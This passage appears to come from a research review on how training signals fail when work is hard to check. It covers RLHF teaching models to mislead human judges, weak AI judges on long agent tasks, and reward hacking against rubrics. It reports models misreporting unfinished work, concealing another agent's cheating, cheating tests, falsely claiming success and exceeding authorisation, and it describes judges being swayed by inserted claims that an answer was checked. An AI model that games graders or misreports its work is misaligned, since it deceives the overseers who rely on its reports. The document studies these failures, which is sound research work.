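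Repeating a question doesn't help against a systematic error, so UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) looks for ways to ask different questions. Assuming that people are wrong on only a small fraction of questions, say 1 per cent, isn't enough, because that fraction depends on which questions they get. A trained system may give its judges questions that rarely come up in ordinary life, and most of these could fall within the 1 per cent that people get wrong. The fraction is also hard to measure when nobody has the right answers. A reply in the comments on the post suggests giving some of the questions to larger and more expert teams with more time, which helps wherever extra effort produces more accurate answers.

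### An experiment with people under time pressure

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model on flawed approval makes real people worse at judging its work. They used two small models with about 7 billion weights, which are now several generations old.

One model answered reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY collection. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, and the model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems from the APPS set. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could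 run it and write their own tests.

During training, automatic rewards replaced the human evaluators. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies. For programs, people in a pilot study had written 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the human evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

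The table compares people's judgements before and after training. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of judgements that were wrong, per cent | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Share of wrong outputs approved, per cent | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

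People approved more of the work, although it was hardly more often correct. The evaluators judging the task-specific model's work had not been much better than chance to begin with, and they ended up worse than chance, choosing the wrong one of two possible answers more than half the time.

The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators relied on their tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8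 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and its fault was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

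### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* During training, the program cut each passage to its first 482 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that about 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. So the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98 per cent of the questions.

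They then retrained with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their tests don't support so strong a claim. When they shortened the passages again with the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model learned so little, but some of the original effect must have depended on the older model or its prompts. The team didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward. In the programming experiment they found milder faults, such as about a third of the problem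 descriptions being cut off, and they doubt that these account for most of that effect.

In a reply printed with the critique, the original team defends hiding the passage as a simulation of judges who have no time to check a long text, and points out that shortened inputs are common in training software. Real judges do often lack the time, but the reading experiment also withheld the text from the model that was supposed to learn from it. The experiment is best read as a test of what a model learns when only persuasion is reliably rewarded. The programming result is stronger evidence about ordinary training, although it depends on ten students and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

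### More time, same answer

Three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-token passage. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the reading questions, so these questions were hard to check only under time pressure. Evaluators who take more time might avoid the problem.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes per question. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then researched the question online. The researchers told them that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 75 per cent of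 the questions.

After this research, participants in the control group were right on 74 per cent of the questions, about as well as they would have done by accepting every answer unread. (A second group, which also had research suggestions from the model, did no better.) Their confidence in the model's answer grew during the research even when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One reasoned that "more often than not, AI is correct". That is sensible reasoning for someone who wants the best guess, but it is useless as supervision, because an evaluator who approves everything has t = f = 1 in the formula above, and the approved work is then exactly as good as the submitted work.

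The research helped somewhat, since participants' confidence rose less when the model was wrong. They were also working outside their own fields, on only 12 questions that the model had got wrong, and experts might do much better. But the participants tended to side with the model even though nobody had trained it to persuade them, and a developer who trained on such judgements would be rewarding the model for its mistakes.

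### Unfinished work that looks finished

In an April 2026 account for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes what may be the same process in commercial models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one job pause while another runs. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. The model's summary presented the old versions as deliberately kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

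Other cases were similar. A set-up script failed with error messages, but the model reported the job as done. In another project, several agents tried different approaches to raising a score, and one was plainly cheating. The model that merged the approaches did not point this out until Greenblatt asked. Separate AI reviewers helped, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled them too.

Greenblatt proposes that models skip parts of tasks because of how training grades work that is hard to check. The skipped parts tended to be difficult ones whose completion a program couldn't easily confirm. Suppose one attempt at such a task tries the difficult part and visibly fails, while another leaves it out and describes everything else at length. A grader who doesn't notice the omission will prefer the second attempt, and over many tasks the model learns to leave things out without saying so. The earlier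 example involved the same blind spot, but with rare-case failures instead of omissions.

The explanation fits the pattern, but Greenblatt infers it from behaviour and presents it as a guess. Some of the cases could instead be due to lack of ability or to the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching that limit, perhaps because training had penalised attempts that exceeded it. Opus 4.6, which has a limit five times as large, abandoned tasks less often, and Greenblatt attributes most of that improvement to the larger limit. A model would admit the omission when asked, which suggests it wasn't simply unaware of it, but this doesn't show what the graders had rewarded.

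Greenblatt also warns that this usage was unusual. Many of the tasks were very large, hard to check or unlike ordinary software work, and agents often ran on them for long periods with nobody watching. Greenblatt expects someone who works closely with a model on typical programming tasks to see far less overselling, so we can't infer from the account how common it is in general.

Greenblatt gives about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the problem will have shrunk greatly, or at least will no longer be among the main obstacles to useful work, and about a 45 per cent chance that it will have almost disappeared. Both figures are for tasks as close to the limits of future models as Greenblatt's were to the limits of Opus 4.6. But Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and automatic checks don't help.

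### What later models show

Reports on later models are mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These results confirm that models misbehave when they can't succeed, but an impossible coding task is not necessarily hard to check, so they bear on only half of Greenblatt's claim. Greenblatt had also guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would be only somewhat better than Opus 4.6. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* calls Anthropic's later description of that model's failings similar in spirit to Greenblatt's complaints, though this is one reader's impression and isn't based on any measurement.

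A related behaviour has improved more clearly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement included a test of whether a model exceeds what its user has authorised when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Also in September, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

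None of these results measures how often a model oversells work that is hard to check, and Greenblatt's year runs until April 2027. Both the measurement and the training are difficult because somebody has to establish what the model really did.

### Waiting for the result

A task that is hard to check today may be much easier to check in six months. People can later see whether a forecast came true, whether a business plan produced the sales it predicted, and whether code works properly for its users. The hospital's reviewers may overlook the fault that loses appointments, but the hospital will find out once appointments go missing. Developers could collect such outcomes and use them as a supervision signal, and they already have some of this evidence in users' complaints and follow-up requests.

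For tasks of this kind, delayed ground truth is a serious answer to the evaluator-limit account, because the signal no longer depends on what a reviewer could see at the time. But training runs can use hundreds of thousands of scored outputs, and few companies could carry out that many business plans to see how they turn out. The model that wrote the plan may also be obsolete by the time the results arrive. Outcomes are noisy too, since a good plan can fail through bad luck, though this error is random, so more cases would help.

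Other tasks never get a clear verdict, or get one far too late. An encryption routine that nobody has broken after two years may be secure, or it may not have attracted a capable attacker. Experts can disagree for years over whether a research programme is promising or a conceptual argument is sound, and time often fails to settle the question. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and then relativity theory led them to abandon it. Physicists could eventually expose the mistake by experiment, but such correction works less well where hypotheses are harder to test, as in psychology. If an AI model is wrongly judged safe, the correction may come too late.

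Delayed rewards may also encourage concealment, because a model scored on what people think of its work after six months does better if its faults stay hidden until then. Greenblatt worries that training on longer and longer outcomes could teach models to tamper with the evidence people will later use to judge them. Delayed rewards are therefore safest when they depend on something the model can't influence, such as next month's rainfall, and riskier when the model also maintains the system, writes the logs and answers the complaints.

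## Automatic checkers and AI judges on harder and longer work

Programs and AI models do much of the scoring in training. They don't get tired as human reviewers do, but their accuracy still varies by task. The simplest way to measure it is to have them score a fixed set of outputs whose quality people have already established. The measured accuracy is probably a best case, since training a model against an evaluator tends to produce outputs that exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

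### Correct answers that a program rejects

A rule-based checker for mathematics takes the final answer from a solution and compares it with a stored one. This works well when the answer is a simple number such as 42, but less well when it is an equation, a matrix or a set of intervals, because people can write each of these in many ways. A checker that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal may still reject (x − 1)(x + 1) when the stored answer is x² − 1.

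*Hybrid Reinforcement*, a study from October 2025, found that a rule-based checker accepted only 10.1 per cent of correct answers (its recall) when the answers were hard to match by rule. Suppose a model writes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. If the checker has a 10.1 per cent chance of accepting each correct one independently, it misses all four about 65 per cent of the time. Every attempt then scores zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. In practice the misses are not independent, because a model tends to write its answers in the same form each time, so some problems would give a good signal and many others none.

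On Principia VerifyBench, a test set from March 2026, a standard rule-based mathematics checker agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 5.95 per cent of cases. A language model asked to decide whether two answers are equivalent agreed in about 95 per cent. Random guessing would agree in about 50 per cent, so the test set must consist largely of cases that are difficult for rule-based checkers, and 5.95 per cent can't be the standard checker's accuracy in ordinary use. But the comparison does show that a language model can handle most of the cases that a rule-based checker misjudges.

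A checker that is too strict rejects some correct work but seldom rewards wrong work, so its signal is more often uninformative than misleading. The larger limitation is that both kinds of checker need a stored answer. Unsolved problems don't have one, and a proof can't be judged by its last line alone.

### Checking compared with solving

When there is no stored answer to compare against, an evaluator has to judge the work itself. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model can produce correct work and how well it can recognise it. Leike thinks checking work is generally easier than producing it. This makes sense for proofs, because the writer has to choose each step from many possibilities, while the checker only has to confirm the steps on the page. But unless the proof is in a formal language, the checker also has to notice what is missing.

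Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, measured how well AI models check competition mathematics. They took 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, most requiring a proof or another open-ended answer, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Filtering left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, marked every step, using the official solutions as a guide, and reviewers checked the marks in three rounds. The work took more than 500 hours. A step failed if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. By this strict standard, 58 per cent of the steps were correct.

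The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps. GPT-5 did best, averaging 86.5 per cent across its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. The weaker models accepted nearly everything. The table gives rates for four models in per cent, calculated from Pandit and colleagues' reported averages. The last column applies the earlier formula for the value of an approval.

| Model as checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Accepted steps that are correct |
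|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 44 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 14 | 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98 | 10 | 60 |

A developer who accepted every step without reading it would be right 58 per cent of the time, so approval by either of the last two models adds almost no information.

Checkers often accepted claims that a proof had only partly established. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim after proving it for a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps.

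Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model specialised in mathematical steps, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark and 37.3 on this one. The score fell partly because the problems were harder, but also because the marking was stricter and the solutions came from stronger models. The three models that wrote the solutions were also used as checkers, and all three most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest writer. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to find.

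When these three models marked their own solutions, they usually marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as evidence that checking is easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would get the same score for marking as for writing, so the result shows only that the models usually did better than if they had approved everything.

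Other results suggest that checking an answer often requires much of the work of solving the problem. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested fast "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing out any reasoning. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct one of two answers, the small decision model Kev-4B was right 66.6 per cent of the time. It reached 88.0 per cent when GPT-5.6 first solved the problem and supplied a reference answer. An ordinary language model of the same size, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 65.6 to 84.0 per cent when it could reason before deciding.

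The generation-verification gap can be narrow when a judge can't confirm an answer without deriving it. A reference answer doesn't help with every task, either. On requests with precise instructions, which many different answers can satisfy, Kev-4B picked the best of four responses 28 per cent of the time when given a reference answer and 50 per cent when given a checklist.

### Long documents

AI judges can fail on long texts even when the question is simple. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge reads a question, a long text and two or more answers. They first tested four open judges with 8 to 70 billion weights on choosing between two answers. Most did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, and one came close to 100 per cent accuracy on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, all four fell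 below 50 per cent, and none recovered consistently on longer texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

At the longest length, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero on one type of task. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so this judge had probably stopped giving usable verdicts. The researchers found that some judges ignored the required answer format or the text itself, and that others gave verdicts that contradicted their own explanations.

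To train better judges, Tang and colleagues had a strong model compare answers using only the relevant passages of a long text. They then restored the rest of the text and trained the new judge on the full version paired with the strong model's verdict. This and a further round of training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 31.3 to 43.9 per cent, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9. Random choices would average 37.5 per cent on the same mix of tasks, so even the improved judge was weak.

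Newer general-purpose models do much better. In November 2026, Subramanian reported these results on pairs from the same benchmark, in per cent by approximate length in tokens.

| Judge | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
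| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 was right on 81.0 per cent of these pairs overall, and its accuracy did not decline steadily as the texts grew longer. The last column is the least reliable because it covers only nine pairs, of which GPT-5.6 got eight right. Opus 5.5 averaged 72.2 per cent, and Haiku 5.5's accuracy still dropped at 32,000 tokens. Some of the remaining errors may be in the benchmark's labels, because Tang and colleagues took them from automatic scores such as word overlap with a reference summary.

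The best judges have therefore largely solved one part of the length problem, finding the relevant passages in a long text and judging them coherently. But in these tests, the judge always had the text it needed.

### Long tasks

An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools. Researchers call the record of its messages, tool calls and their results a trajectory. Judging a trajectory means deciding what the agent achieved, which can differ from what it reports.

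*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. In each pair, two agents attempt the same task, and the judge must pick the better attempt. AI models assigned the labels, and two people independently judged 291 pairs as a check. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A judge of this quality is still useful for choosing among attempts. On a separate test of tool use, an agent's first attempts scored 48.7, and using Qwen-Plus to pick the best of four raised the score to 55.1. Perfect choices would have given 61.5, so the judge achieved about half the possible gain.

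Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench was fairly stable for inputs of under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that read both trajectories at once, probably because they had twice as much to read. Few pairs can be this long, though, since the longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens, including its tool descriptions. A larger number of turns did not by itself make general language models less accurate as judges. They averaged 60.2 per cent on trajectories of up to 5 turns and 65.8 per cent on those with more than 30. Reward models that return a single score fell from 56.8 to 52.0 per cent over the same range.

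The kinds of mistakes the judges made are more informative than the length curve. In one trajectory, an assistant helps a user with a clinic's data systems for dozens of messages. The user then asks for a script to get around a security check that requires a supervisor's badge. The assistant should refuse, but Wang and colleagues found that judges often fail to penalise a safety violation that follows a long run of helpful work. Weak judges also tend to reward an agent for completing the original plan after the user has changed the request. In both cases, the decisive evidence is a small part of the record, and the rest makes the agent look good.

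*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 trajectories of up to 100 steps from agents that operate computers and phones through the screen. Three people labelled each trajectory, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Then 27 AI judges read the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, viewed the last five screenshots, and judged whether the agent had completed its task.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 89.7 per cent. Its score fell to 69.7 per cent on a set of 284 difficult cases, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on. Roughly 70 per cent of the cases in that set were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about the same.

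Across the full collection, the judges wrongly approved work three times as often as they wrongly rejected it, and approvals of unfinished work made up two thirds of all their mistakes. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to insert an image into a technical drawing but saved the file successfully at the end, so the record looked like that of a finished task even though the drawing was wrong.

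Sun and colleagues pooled the results of eight judges on an outside benchmark, OSWorld, to see how length affects judging. Accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 once a trajectory passed 16 steps, and 88 per cent of the mistakes on this benchmark were false approvals. The researchers' explanation is that the last five screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task. If the agent changed a setting in step 10, for example, the final screens may not show whether the change worked.

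The explanation is plausible, but another of their experiments complicates it. On their own collection, varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 changed each judge's accuracy by only two or three points, with no consistent trend. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. The judges evidently relied much more on this text than on the screenshots, and may have missed evidence that the screenshots contained. But even 16 screenshots leave out most of a 100-step task, so missing evidence could still be part of the cause.

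The fall to 0.57 warrants caution for two other reasons. The judge was scored against OSWorld's automatic tests, which are imperfect. And failed attempts may be more common among long trajectories, as they are in the researchers' own collection. If so, a judge that approved the same share of failures at every length would still err more often on long trajectories. The reported rise in false approvals, from 0.20 to 0.37, doesn't rule this out. Those figures account for nearly all the errors (0.24 and 0.43), so they appear to be shares of all trajectories rather than of failed ones.

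Subramanian tested GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, which were not among the 27 judges, on 292 trajectories of agents using the web. Given one successful and one failed trajectory, GPT-5.6 without reasoning would rate the successful one higher about 91 per cent of the time, and Opus 5.5 about 93 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they do not separate short tasks from long ones. Better reading should help a judge notice a late violation or a changed request, but a judge that never received a screenshot would still need a fuller record or access to the computer itself.

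### Judging by appearances

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is correct can usually still tell which is longer or more polished. Reward models can learn to rely on length and polish because they help predict people's choices. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70 per cent of the training comparisons, perhaps because careful answers tend to be longer. Using length alone, a reward model could score the longer answer 0.85 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would then predict a 70 per cent chance that people prefer the longer answer, which fits the data better than an even chance does. Learning to spot subtle mistakes might improve the fit further, but it is much harder. The problem gets worse when the work is hard to check, because the people comparing the answers also have to rely on how they look.

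The RM-Bench benchmark measures the effect by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. In Subramanian's tests, Kev-4B chose correctly 87.6 per cent of the time when the better answer was more elaborate, and 61.6 per cent when the worse answer was more elaborate. For GPT-5.6 without reasoning, the figures were 92.2 and 83.6 per cent. Kev-4B's gap disappeared when it was given a reference answer, which suggests that it had relied on style because it didn't know which answer was right.

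Subramanian also added a note to wrong answers stating that someone had checked them against the solution. The note reversed 77.3 per cent of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts, but only 2.3 per cent of those from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Among the 14 decision models, the rate ranged from 0 to 49 per cent. Stronger judges had more trouble with tone. When the better answer was given an angry tone, GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Opus 5.5 each changed about nine verdicts in ten. A user might reasonably prefer the politer answer too, so some of these changes may not be mistakes.

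When judges evaluate agents, visible effort can have the same effect as length. Wang and colleagues found that judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that simply answered the question. The judges also gave agents credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything.

### Combining weak judges

Adding judges, like adding human reviewers, helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If three judges were each right 89 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be right about 97 per cent of the time. In OSReward, however, a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because judges from different companies tended to misjudge the same trajectories.

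Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge gave the correct verdict in 99 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence that the judges are reliable, because if one judge approved everything and another rejected everything, one of them would always be correct, but their verdicts would not show which.

Asking the same judge repeatedly may not help. In Hard2Verify, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by the open model gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single judgment. But letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a measure that penalises a checker for favouring one verdict.

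Agreement between judges can be more useful for selecting training data than for settling difficult cases. Sun and colleagues kept only the trajectories on which strong judges were almost unanimous, about 85 per cent of them, and used these to train a 9-billion-parameter judge. With a further stage of training aimed at false approvals, its accuracy on the difficult cases rose from 39.4 to 60.2 per cent. Much of that gain came from the judge becoming stricter, because most of the difficult cases were failures. The average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures rose less, from 55.9 to 61.9 per cent. Filtering by agreement also removes many of the cases that judges find hard and keeps those on which they all make the same mistake.

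A cheap judge can also send the cases it is uncertain about to a stronger one. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can identify the answer that follows the instructions, Subramanian had the decision model pplx-decider send 17 per cent of cases to Opus 5.5. The pair matched the 91.7 per cent accuracy of Opus 5.5 alone at about a fifth of the cost. On JudgeBench, the cheap judge sent 41 per cent of cases to the stronger one, and the pair reached 91.5 per cent accuracy, below the 94.4 per cent of Opus 5.5 alone.

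This approach depends on choosing the right threshold for how uncertain the cheap judge must be before it escalates a case to a stronger one. On a third benchmark, RewardBench 2, Subramanian set the threshold using a small sample that was easier than the rest. The decision model Jev then escalated no cases, and accuracy stayed at 82.0 per cent, whereas Opus 5.5 would have reached 90.5. Subramanian recommends setting the threshold with a few hundred labelled examples from the intended task, but developers lack reliable labels for work that people can't check.

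## What optimisation does to an imperfect signal

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy on one set of outputs, but training changes the outputs the policy produces. The policy learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including outputs the judge overrates, so a signal that ranks ordinary outputs correctly can end up rewarding bad ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

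### How selection finds the errors

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a stock phrase that makes a judge give it full marks, regardless of the rest of the answer. The phrase will appear in about 0.2 per cent of random pairs of answers, so it can lower the judge's measured accuracy on those pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. A developer then uses the judge for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. With 16 answers, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1.6 per cent. With 1,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. With 5,000 answers, the judge's choice therefore nearly always depends on the phrase, even though its accuracy on random pairs hasn't changed.

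Reinforcement learning makes a successful trick more common, so it doesn't need thousands of answers to one question. In the group method from the coding example, each passing program had an advantage of about +1.7 when 4 of 16 passed. If only 1 of 16 gets the reward, its advantage is about +3.9. The optimiser therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, whether they are good answers or tricks.

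Ordinary random error does much less damage. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each following a bell curve of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 2 points better than average. The score overstates the answer's quality, but picking high-scoring answers still improves quality. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those scoring slightly lower, for example because stock phrases have replaced content.

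### Where true quality peaks

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a large reward model's score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimised a policy against those. The true reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

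They described the true reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each output the policy now writes, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average the results. The gain in true reward is

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

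The constants a and b are positive, and the researchers fitted them separately for each method. Roughly, a reflects how much the policy gains at first, and b reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

The true reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times that distance. The gain falls to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

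Best-of-n sampling moves a policy slowly, since choosing among n answers gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of only log n − (n − 1)/n. Let d be the square root of that divergence, and suppose the gain in true quality is d(a − bd). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each update starts where the last one stopped. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which slows the movement.

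The curves are less useful for deciding when to stop training, because a developer can estimate a and b only by measuring true quality during training, and nobody has that measurement for tasks that are hard to check. The formulas also come from simulated preferences and models that are now old, though their general shape has held up better than the particular numbers.

### Rubrics in training

For open-ended work such as medical advice, many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Splitting quality into separate criteria makes the signal easier to inspect, but it is still a proxy for quality.

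In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, using the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, mark answers to questions outside the training set. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians, the two judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 per cent at step 600.

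The stronger judge can be wrong too. A constant bias would only shift its curve up or down, but errors that change with the answers could bend it. Quality probably did fall, though, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all those to the science prompts ran to the length limit.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues drop a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion counts towards the reward every time. They score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the stronger judge's scores in per cent and the gaps in percentage points.

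| | No dropout | About 30 per cent dropped | About 50 per cent dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, best score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, gap between judges over those steps | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| ResearchQA, best score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| ResearchQA, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
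| ResearchQA, gap between judges over those steps | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On ResearchQA the score still fell 18.0 points from its peak with 30 per cent of criteria dropped and 16.4 points with 50 per cent. Dropout mostly preserved demanding content. At step 600, it raised the share of criteria met from 41.9 to 55.9 per cent for those requiring a comparison, but only from 59.5 to 63.4 per cent for those requiring an example. Repetition in the rubrics weakens the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, the policy is still rewarded for it three times in four. Dropping near-duplicates together improved the results further.

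A better judge helps more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the judges used in training with a panel of three stronger models. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent of both. The researchers then trained policies against each judge and, at every checkpoint, measured the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected.

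With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science prompts. Although this judge was right about most criteria on ordinary answers, by the end most of the new credit the policy was learning to get was given in error. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

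The stronger judge couldn't correct for the rubric's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

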